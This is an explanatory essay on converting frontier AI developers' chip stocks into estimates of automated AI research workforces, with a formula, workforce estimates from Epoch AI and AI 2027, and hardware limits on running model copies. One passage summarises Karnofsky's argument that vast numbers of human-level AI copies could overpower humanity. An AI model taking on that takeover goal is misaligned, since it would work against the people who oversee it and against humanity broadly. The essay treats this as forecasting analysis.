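# Compute stock as the size of an automated AI research workforce

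## What does it mean to treat a chip stock as a research workforce?

Researchers and computer chips are the two main resources that companies use to improve frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Until recently the two were separate. People had the ideas and wrote the code, and chips ran it. AI systems that can do research make the two less separate, because an AI researcher is a program that runs on the same chips human researchers were already using. A developer's *compute stock* is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, owned or rented. Once AI does the research, that stock limits both how many researchers the developer has and how many experiments they can run.

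Forecasters use this conversion of chips into researchers to estimate how fast AI would progress after automation. Under the same conversion, the developer with the most chips has the largest research staff, so one might expect it to pull ahead of its competitors. That conclusion depends on several inferences, some much less certain than others.

### Three uses of the same chips

In *training*, a large cluster of chips spends weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers that make up a model until it performs well. *Inference* means running the finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to work through a research problem. *Experiments* are trial runs, mostly far smaller than the final training run, that researchers use to test an idea before committing to a large run. A chip can do only one of these at a time.

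The research group Epoch AI measures chip stocks in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the processing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of about 1.74 million units for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's true figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving its products and research and development (R&D). In 2024, it used most of its R&D compute for experiments and a smaller part for final training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their compute stock depends largely on how much they can afford to rent from cloud companies.

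Chips can move between research projects quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to high-security environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), chip use on Astra-class training fell 59% in the following week, and a shift to other models accounted for about 85% of the drop. Taking chips away from paying customers is harder because it reduces revenue.

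### Why copies are cheap

Each human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, then months to recruit and bring up to speed. A trained model is a file that can be loaded onto more chips to create another *copy*, a running instance that works on its own task. Every copy starts with everything the model learned in training, and many copies can share one chip.

In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) writes that a lab would train and onboard one automated researcher "and then make replicas". Training a model takes vastly more computation than running a single copy, so anyone with enough chips to train one can run a great many copies of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each able to work independently on unrelated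 tasks.

### The identity

The size of the resulting workforce is a product of three terms:

**N = e × (share of chips running researchers) × K**

K is the compute stock, in H100-equivalents. The share is the fraction of K that the developer uses for running AI researchers rather than for training, experiments and customers. N is the number of *researcher-equivalents*, where one researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher working at human speed. The *efficiency* e is the number of researcher-equivalents that one H100-equivalent of inference compute yields.

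Suppose a developer has K = 1,000,000, uses a tenth of its chips to run researchers, and has e = 2. It then has 2 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 researcher-equivalents. Doubling its chips would raise that to 400,000. So would software that runs the same researchers on half the computation, since e would rise to 4 with the same chips. Doubling the share of chips that run researchers would have the same effect, but would take chips away from other uses.

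Most of the difficulty comes from e, which combines the number of copies a chip can run with the amount of useful work each copy does, so a large number of copies can amount to a small workforce. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider the possibility that the first fully automated researchers need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people. However, e is raised by copies working around the clock, and they may also think faster than people do, which would raise it further.

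Software progress raises e over time. Eth and Davidson estimate, with substantial uncertainty, that the efficiency of running language models doubles about every six months. Their estimate is a compromise between a doubling time of about eight months, from studies of training efficiency, and one of about four months, from falling prices. Doubling every six months quadruples efficiency each year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's chip stock also quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If both trends held and the share stayed constant, N would grow sixteenfold in a year.

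Doubling the chip stock and doubling inference efficiency are interchangeable in the formula but less so in a laboratory. New chips can run both AI researchers and experiments. More efficient inference lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it helps with experiments only where the same technique also reduces the compute they need.

### The claim in its strong form

The formula is true by definition. The contested claim is that once AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, chips replace hiring as the limit on research. A developer would then buy or rent chips instead of competing for a small pool of talented people, and its research workforce would grow on the day the chips came online.

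According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), only thousands of people work on frontier AI R&D today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Three further assumptions are needed to conclude from this that the developer with the most chips progresses fastest.

1. **Chips to copies.** More chips must mean proportionally more researcher-equivalents. Two developers with equal stocks can differ here if one has a more efficient model, or if one has to keep most of its chips serving customers.
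2. **Copies to research output.** More researcher-equivalents must mean faster discovery. Researchers need experiments to find out which of their ideas work, and, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it, "compute without researchers has nothing worth running".
3. **Research output to relative progress.** Faster discovery must move a developer ahead of its rivals. It may fail to if they learn its methods, or if the developer with more chips started from far enough behind.

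In that last link, the *leader* is the developer ahead in AI capability and the *follower* is the one behind, regardless of which has more chips.

A weakness in any link reduces the advantage that a given lead in chips brings. Even Aschenbrenner, a strong believer in the idea, expects output to grow far less than the number of copies. He imagines a million times more research effort and predicts progress about ten times faster. He calls the tenfold estimate conservative and names limited compute for experiments as the most important reason the gain would not be larger.

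### Where the idea came from

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made an early and very explicit version of this calculation to argue that AI systems of merely human ability could overpower humanity through sheer numbers. His Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that training a human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The computing power used to train the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each.

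Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which tries to bound the computation that transformative AI might need, and he presents the result as a simplified example. The example also has a practical gap, because a developer that spent its whole budget renting chips for the training run would have a model but no workforce. This would probably not last long, since a working system tends to attract money, and anyone with twice the training budget could run a huge number of copies. But it shows why K has to mean the chips a developer can use now, not the ones it used last year.

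The Cold Takes essay also describes a feedback loop. The copies research how to use computing power more efficiently, which lets the same hardware run more copies. In the notation above, a higher N raises e, which raises N further.

Aschenbrenner's essays of June 2024 applied the argument to AI research itself. He took the chips he expected labs to have for inference in 2027 and converted the text they could generate into hours of human thought. That gave him about 200 million human-equivalents, or 100 million if the lab kept half its chips for experiments. Halving the number applies the share term. It also makes explicit a choice that Karnofsky's version left out, between using a chip to run a researcher and using it to run an experiment.

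### Growth with no new chips

Eth and Davidson asked whether the feedback loop could sustain itself. They define a *software intelligence explosion* as self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software, with the chip stock held fixed. The fixed stock distinguishes it from the two other feedback loops that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes. In a software intelligence explosion, N can grow enormously while K stays constant.

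Eth and Davidson's toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips hold two researchers. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. That series adds up to eight months, at which point the model gives infinite progress, which is impossible in reality. The model's useful result is that research accelerates if each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice the work of the last. From past rates of software progress and growth in the number of researchers, Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software is probably on the accelerating side. They also expect that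 experiments and the months needed for each training run would slow the process, though perhaps not stop it.

The chip stock still matters in this model because it sets the size of the starting workforce. If the same developer had twice the chips, it would start with two researchers. Every doubling would then take half as long, so the eight months would become four. A fixed advantage in chips therefore becomes a widening gap in capability, as long as research needs only papers and the number of papers always grows in proportion to the number of authors.

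### How far automation has gone

All of this concerns a world in which AI does the whole job. GovAI reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, writing in a personal capacity, co-wrote the paper that GovAI summarizes.

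The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Its model Claude investigated how much of the work in each category AI was doing, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26% is the share of work at the level just below full autonomy, where people give high-level instructions and supervise. Over 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration, and none was fully autonomous. The measure deserves some caution because Claude is grading Claude's contribution, but lenient grading would not easily explain a rise from 1% to 26% if the method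 stayed the same.

Counts of running agents are also rising, and they are easy to mistake for N. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work, up from less than one before June. These figures measure how long agents run, so an agent that spends a day on something a researcher would finish in an hour still counts as a full agent-workday.

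OpenAI's staff also still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. While agents depend on people in these ways, doubling a lab's chips doesn't add people to steer the extra agents, so hiring continues to limit research.

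Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate or plateau as more AI research was automated. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on the workshop, warned that new data might not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

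## How many AI researchers could a lab run on its chips?

Forecasters usually estimate this number by counting *tokens*, the pieces of text that language models read and write, which average about three-quarters of a word each. They calculate how many tokens a set of chips can generate in a day, then divide by the number of tokens a model needs to do one day of human work. The second figure adds more of the uncertainty because it is closer to guesswork, while the chips' daily output is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

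### From a training run to a workforce

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Many models use only some of them for any given token, called the active parameters. Each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, so a model with P active parameters needs about 2P operations to generate a token.

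Training costs more per token. The model first processes the token much as it would when running, which takes 2P operations. The training software then works backward through the same parameters to calculate how each should change, which takes about 4P more. That makes 6P operations per token, or 6PD for a training run on D tokens. Dividing the cost of the run by the cost of generating one token gives the number of tokens the same computation could generate:

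**6PD ÷ 2P = 3D**

The amount of computation used to train a model is enough to generate about three times as much text as the model read in training. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs proportionally more computation both to train and to run.

Suppose a model has 500 billion active parameters (P = 5 × 10¹¹) and trains on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10¹³). Training takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Generating a token takes 10¹² operations, so the same amount of computation could generate 6 × 10¹³ tokens. An AI researcher that writes 10 tokens a second around the clock writes about 320 million tokens a year. The computation used for training could therefore run about 190,000 AI researchers for a year.

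A researcher-year is an amount of work, so converting it to a headcount requires knowing how long the run lasted. If the run took 100 days, the same chips could do those 190,000 researcher-years of work in the next 100 days by running about 690,000 researchers at once. If the lab did the same run in 50 days on twice as many chips, it could run about 1.4 million.

### Which assumptions carry the result

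The 3D rule assumes that chips do as many useful operations per second when they generate text as when they train. They usually do fewer, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of the time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips ran at only 5% to 30% of peak speed during inference in 2025. If a cluster reached 40% of its peak in training and 10% in inference, the 190,000 researcher-years would shrink to about 48,000.

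AI researchers also use computation for every token of code, logs or papers they read. Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce if every chip ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, the figure was 6 billion, and with 128,000 it was 500 million. The drop is probably smaller in practice, since a model in a long working session can reuse much of what it has already processed. Even so, an AI researcher that keeps a large codebase in context needs far more computation than one that answers short questions.

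The rate of 10 tokens a second is also an assumption. It is close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to reach the same result. Current models often write long passages of reasoning that the user never sees, and each hidden token takes as much compute as a visible one. If the 10 tokens a second counted only finished work, and a model wrote nine tokens of hidden reasoning for each of them, the number of researchers would fall tenfold. If the rate refers to thinking, it already includes the hidden reasoning.

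Failed attempts also use compute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If every attempt had the same 46% chance of success, each success would take 2.2 attempts on average, and the effective workforce would be a little under half its nominal size. But failures cluster by type of task. The same agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems, and repeatedly retrying a problem the model can't solve uses more compute without getting any more work done.

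These losses multiply, so a fourfold loss from utilization, a tenfold loss from hidden reasoning and a twofold loss from failures would together reduce 190,000 researcher-years to about 2,400.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Using figures from around September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It put OpenAI's compute stock at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and thought 44% of these, or 480,000, went to inference. After allowing for low utilization, those chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so each token took 100 billion to 600 billion operations. That works out to between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

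Epoch AI's second calculation started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added 25% for outside software that calls OpenAI's models, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods produced a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then needed to know how many tokens make up a human workday, and here its two methods disagreed widely:

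- **Thinking speed.** At 380 words a minute, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would then equal about 80 million workers.
- **Completed tasks.** The evaluation organization METR has measured how long software tasks take people and whether AI can do them. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full workday. That gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

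Combining these, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. In the notation N = e × share × K, the median implies that e is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent of inference compute, and the interval implies a range from just under 1 to more than 600.

An older method, similar to the one behind Karnofsky's 2022 calculation, compares hardware, whereas the token methods try to compare work. It divides the available computation by an estimate of what a human brain does. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, OpenAI's inference chips would equal only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures imply about 60 times.) The number is low because GPT-5, writing at the speed of human thought, would need at most about 5 trillion operations a second, or 1/200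 of the brain estimate.

The 7 million figure applies only to tasks that models could already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because people could do many tasks that the models of the time could not do with any amount of inference compute. The exchange rate between model tokens and human work also varies between tasks. GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator would think while doing the same job, and there is no reason to expect the rate for AI research to match the rate for translation or short software tasks. OpenAI was also using most of those 480,000 H100-equivalents to serve customers, so it could have put all 7 million workers on research only by turning its users away.

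### Chip counts and a tenfold change in tokens

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives more recent chip counts for five developers, as of the end of 2025. The last three columns of the table below convert a tenth of each developer's chips into researcher-equivalents. All three use the ratio from the GPT-5 estimate, about 40 million tokens a day per H100-equivalent, and differ only in how many tokens they assume a day of human work takes.

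| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | 800,000 tokens per workday | 8 million tokens | 80 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 8.6 million | 860,000 | 86,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 7.8 million | 780,000 | 78,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 5.9 million | 590,000 | 59,000 |
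| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 4.9 million | 490,000 | 49,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79 million) | 3.1 million | 310,000 | 31,000 |

The first two token figures are the ends of the range from METR's tasks. The third allows for research being harder than those tasks, and it isn't excessive by current standards. In August 2026, the top tenth of users in OpenAI's research organization each used more than $7,000 of tokens a day at public prices. Epoch AI calculated that $300 a day buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. At that price, $7,000 would buy more than 100 million.

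OpenAI has less than three times as many chips as SpaceXAI, while each column of the table shows a workforce one-tenth the size of the one to its left. A developer whose model needs a third as many tokens per task could match the workforce of a rival with three times its chips. The table assumes that every developer gets the same number of tokens from each chip and needs the same number for each workday, so it is a poor guide to which of the five would have the largest research staff.

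Epoch AI puts the total staff of the frontier labs at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. A tenth of OpenAI's chips could generate about 7 trillion tokens a day, or 700 million for each of those people. That is nearly 3,000 times as many tokens as a person thinks in a workday. Eth and Davidson considered the possibility that the first automated researchers would be roughly that inefficient. Even then, a tenth of OpenAI's chips could run enough AI researchers to match the labs' entire human staff, provided the AI researchers could do the whole job.

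The chip counts also have weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this to a chip count using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud computing spending gave a similar count, 1.64 million. Anthropic's count depends on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI lab.

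K also depends on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on capacity that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out, which is appropriate for estimating the research workforce because OpenAI probably can't switch those chips to research. But its count for Anthropic includes comparable chips at outside cloud companies, which make up perhaps a tenth of the total.

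All of these stocks have probably grown a lot since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates Anthropic's bill for chips and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter. Outside forecasts cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggest that both companies' chip stocks could roughly quadruple over the year. Some of Anthropic's growth came from a competitor, SpaceX, which agreed in May to rent it the entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

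H100-equivalents may also understate how quickly the number of copies a lab could run is growing. The *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, treats processing speed as a strong proxy for inference compute. But Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew nearly twice as much as processing speed, which rose 2.6-fold.

### What counts as a copy

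Estimates of the number of "copies" can differ widely because the word has at least three meanings. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 instances of a model at once, each writing 80 tokens a second. The lab has 1,000 copies if we count *running instances*. Each instance writes about ten times as fast as a person thinks, so the lab has 10,000 copies if we adjust for *speed*. N is the third count, which measures copies by *work of equal value*. If the model needs 50 tokens where a person needs one, the instances do as much work as 200 people during office hours, or 600 if they also run through the night.

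The other two counts are still useful to a lab. The number of instances determines how many separate tasks it can pursue at once. An instance's speed and the number of tokens a task takes determine how long the task lasts. In this example, an instance writes ten times as fast as a person but would need five times as many working hours to finish a task. The lab would have many slow workers, which is a problem if each step of a project depends on the one before.

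Most published figures count either running time, as OpenAI's agent-workdays do, or tokens. Token use is growing much faster than any developer's chip stock. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median token use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Later data in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, on the value of the tokens that researchers used, show no sign of a slowdown. If tokens were a good measure of N, the median researcher's AI staff would have grown 56-fold in seven months. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity.

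Costs are no more reliable for estimating headcount. The creator of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, was billed $1.3 million in a month for 100 agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, optimized settings would have reduced this to about $300,000. An estimate of the number of agents based on the bill could therefore be wrong by a factor of four.

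Measuring whether AI and human work are equal in value is much harder, even setting aside whether many weak researchers can replace a few excellent ones. A lab would need to know how long people take to reach the same result, but METR (2026) found that most benchmarks for AI research report either no human baseline or only the score people reached after 8 or 40 hours. Experiments that compare researchers' productivity with and without AI are very difficult to run accurately. METR also thinks it plausible that agents can solve "textbook" or "toy" problems well but be unable to improve the highly optimized algorithms that frontier labs use.

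## Which hardware figure limits the number of copies?

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip does arithmetic. To run AI researchers, a chip also has to hold the model and the text each copy is working on, and move both to its processors many times a second. When copies work through long documents and logs, memory usually limits the number of copies before arithmetic does. Two stocks with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore support very different numbers of copies.

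### Reading in bulk, writing one token at a time

A copy alternates between reading input, such as a task, code or experimental results, and writing its reasoning or an answer. Engineers call the reading stage *prefill* and the writing stage *decode*, and the two put very different demands on a chip.

When a copy reads, its whole input is already available, so the chip can process all the tokens together. It fetches the first layer of the model's parameters from memory, applies them to every token, and moves on to the next layer. One pass through the parameters serves thousands of tokens. The chip also saves a set of numbers for each token so that the model doesn't have to process the text again later. This *stored context* (also called the KV cache) grows with every token the copy reads or writes.

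A model can't write this way, because each new token depends on the one before it. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that the chip has to read all of the model's parameters and the copy's entire stored context for every token.

Epoch AI calculated how long Kimi K2.6 would take to read and write tokens on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, moves up to 576 terabytes a second between memory and processors, and does up to 7.2 × 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations a second. Reading 8,000 tokens for each of 100 copies takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about one millisecond of data movement. Writing 1,000 tokens for a single copy takes 868 milliseconds of data movement and less than one millisecond of arithmetic, so the processors would be idle more than 99% of the time.

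The remedy is to run many copies together, because once a layer's parameters reach the processors, the chip can use them to work on the next token for every copy. The number of copies that share a pass is the *batch size*. With a batch of 100, the rack generates 1,000 tokens for each copy in about 918 milliseconds, a hundred times the output of a single copy in 6% more time.

### The four limits

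Suppose a group of chips runs B copies of a model with P active parameters. The parameters take up W bytes of memory, and each copy's stored context takes up C bytes. Four hardware figures then limit what the group can do:

| Hardware figure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | tokens per second for each copy ≤ bandwidth ÷ (W + B × C) |
| Operations per second | tokens per second for each copy ≤ operations per second ÷ (2P × B) |
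| Memory capacity | number of copies B ≤ (memory − W) ÷ C |
| Links between chips | tokens per second for each copy ≤ 1 ÷ delay per token |

The second row is generous, because it leaves out the arithmetic for reading input and for consulting the stored context.

At small batch sizes, W is nearly all of the data to be moved, and memory bandwidth limits the speed. Under that limit, a GB200 rack running one copy of Kimi could generate at most about 1,150 tokens a second. In practice, the links between chips limit the speed further. The model is too big for one chip, so the chips have to exchange partial results at each layer. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, which by itself would limit a copy to 200 tokens a second. Some of the delay comes from software, so faster links would remove only part of it.

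At large batch sizes with short contexts, arithmetic speed limits the number of copies. Moving the parameters once serves many copies, but each copy needs its own calculations. Epoch AI puts the crossover on this rack at about 870 copies if each reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Past that point, adding a copy slows all the others, and total output stays the same.

Long contexts change this because copies working on different things can't share a stored context. If each copy's stored context has size C, the group's total output can't exceed bandwidth ÷ C, however large the batch. Kimi stores about 35 kilobytes per token, so C is about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. The bandwidth ceiling on total output is therefore 16 times lower for the longer context.

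Memory is more likely than arithmetic to limit the number of copies, although in Epoch AI's figures for 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 copies. Those figures assume that every request reads all its input afresh, and the arithmetic for reading grows faster than the length of the text. Agents reread much less. In Quilici, Shan and Ibarra's *AgentX* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that work over many turns, more than 95% of the input is already in the stored context. An AI researcher that spends a day on one codebase probably behaves in much the same way.

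The stored context also has to stay somewhere between turns. If it doesn't fit in memory, the chip has to discard it and reread the text later, which adds arithmetic. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested this with 512 coding sessions on one eight-chip server. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), 60% of the server's reading work repeated text it had already processed. Adding a shared pool of flash storage for the contexts raised output 3.7-fold on the same chips. WEKA has an obvious interest in this result, but the test shows how a lab could get more work from the same compute stock.

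Software can also use idle processors. A chip can read one copy's input while it writes another copy's output, because reading mainly needs arithmetic and writing mainly needs bandwidth. A small model can also predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this prediction method triples the speed of writing at a fixed batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The method uses spare arithmetic capacity, so it stops raising output once the processors are fully busy.

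### The AI 2027 forecast

Romeo Dean applied these limits to automated researchers in the compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025. He imagined a chip that a leading lab might design for itself by 2027, with 720 TB a second of bandwidth and 17.8 TB of memory. He calculated how many copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model could run on 1,000 such chips.

The chip is hypothetical, but its bandwidth and memory are no longer unusual. Dean gave it 60 times the silicon area of an H100, so it is closer to a rack than to an ordinary chip. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips has 576 TB a second of bandwidth and 20.7 TB of memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 21,000 such racks by the end of 2025. The model looks less realistic because it has at least 30 times as many active parameters as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

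In Dean's first setting, which has many slow copies, each chip holds the whole model, which takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter. He reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for stored contexts, enough for 440 copies at about 25 GB each. To generate one token for every copy, the chip has to read 5 TB of parameters and 11 TB of contexts, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand chips therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

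Memory capacity sets the number of copies here and bandwidth sets their speed. But the arithmetic is also close to its limit. Each token takes 2 × 10¹³ operations, so one chip needs

**440 × 45 × 2 × 10¹³ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.**

Dean rates the chip at 100 H100s, or about 10¹⁷ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast, its peak is also 4 × 10¹⁷, so writing output alone would keep every processor busy all the time. If the copies read 25 tokens for every token they write, and 95% of that input is already in the stored context, they would also process 1.25 new input tokens for each one written, which more than doubles the arithmetic. More bandwidth alone would therefore do little to increase the number of copies this chip can run.

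Epoch AI's test runs implied that real chips reach about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated bandwidth. If the same were true of Dean's chip, the bandwidth limit would fall from 45 tokens a second to about 14.

The 25 GB allowed for each copy's context matters as much as any of the chip's specifications. Dean describes a model with 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide, and contexts that average 20,000 tokens. Storing such a context in full would take about 250 GB at 4 bits per number, so only 44 copies would fit on a chip. The 25 GB figure therefore assumes that the model compresses its stored context tenfold. This is plausible because Kimi, a much smaller model, needs only 0.7 GB for the same length of text. Further compression would let more copies fit but would hardly raise total output, because the chip can't compute more than 20,000 tokens a second for a model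 this large.

On a GB300 rack, the same assumptions give a similar result, about 560 copies at 30 tokens a second, but the rack would use only about a third of its peak 4-bit arithmetic. Here bandwidth does limit writing speed, because the rack has far more arithmetic per unit of bandwidth than Dean's chip.

Dean's second setting runs few copies at high speed. It spreads each set of parameters over ten chips and uses it to serve only ten copies, so the 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies. Writing one token for each of the ten copies requires moving about 5.3 TB. The ten chips together can move 7,200 TB a second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second.

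| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Share of peak arithmetic | about 100% | about 7% |

Making each copy 30 times faster reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much research benefits from faster copies rather than more copies.

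The fast setting also assumes that the links between the ten chips cause no delay. At 1,350 tokens a second, the chips have 0.74 milliseconds for each token, or about 3 microseconds per layer, to do the calculations and exchange the results. The 5-millisecond delay that Epoch AI found on today's hardware is nearly seven times as long as the chips have for a whole token.

Dean expected labs to choose a setting in between. For early 2027, he forecast 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips, about 6% of the leading lab's compute. This would use 86% of the chips' peak arithmetic, so the forecast is optimistic for the same reason as the first setting.

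Dean's figures for the end of 2027 are inconsistent. The forecast's table lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second in the fourth quarter, with a model that has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters. The summary gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which Dean equates to 500 words, or roughly 670 tokens, a second. At those rates, the summary's copies would produce about 2.6 times as much text as the table's. The summary may describe the last days of the year and the table an average over three months, but Dean doesn't say so. A headcount taken from the forecast is therefore ambiguous unless it is cited with its source, the table or the summary.

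### The trade-off on real hardware

Measurements suggest that raising each user's speed reduces a chip's total output more than Dean's calculation implies. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Each chip went from serving about 236 users to less than one.

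The benchmarking organization MLCommons published a similar result in November 2026 for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest rack. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack generated about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each request. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each. Running each copy five times as fast therefore reduced the number of copies about 300-fold. SemiAnalysis found about the same reduction for a tenfold gain in speed, whereas the reduction between Dean's two settings was 440-fold for a thirtyfold gain. Delays between chips probably explain much of the difference, since they matter most when a few copies run very fast.

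Better software can reduce the trade-off. SemiAnalysis reports that a program called TileRT reached 340 tokens a second for each user on an eight-chip server. Different hardware can also help. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer, which moves data at 21,000 TB a second by Dean's figures but holds only 44 GB. A lab would need 12 just to hold Kimi's parameters. The design is very good for speed and poor for running huge numbers of copies with long contexts, and a reader could not infer either from a single figure for processing speed.

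### Epoch AI's inference index

Epoch AI's *Inference Performance Index* is meant to deal with this problem. It compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how much of a fixed workload, made up of tasks typical of AI agents, each type of chip could handle relative to a GB300. The score depends on how the chips are connected, so the same chip can have two different scores.

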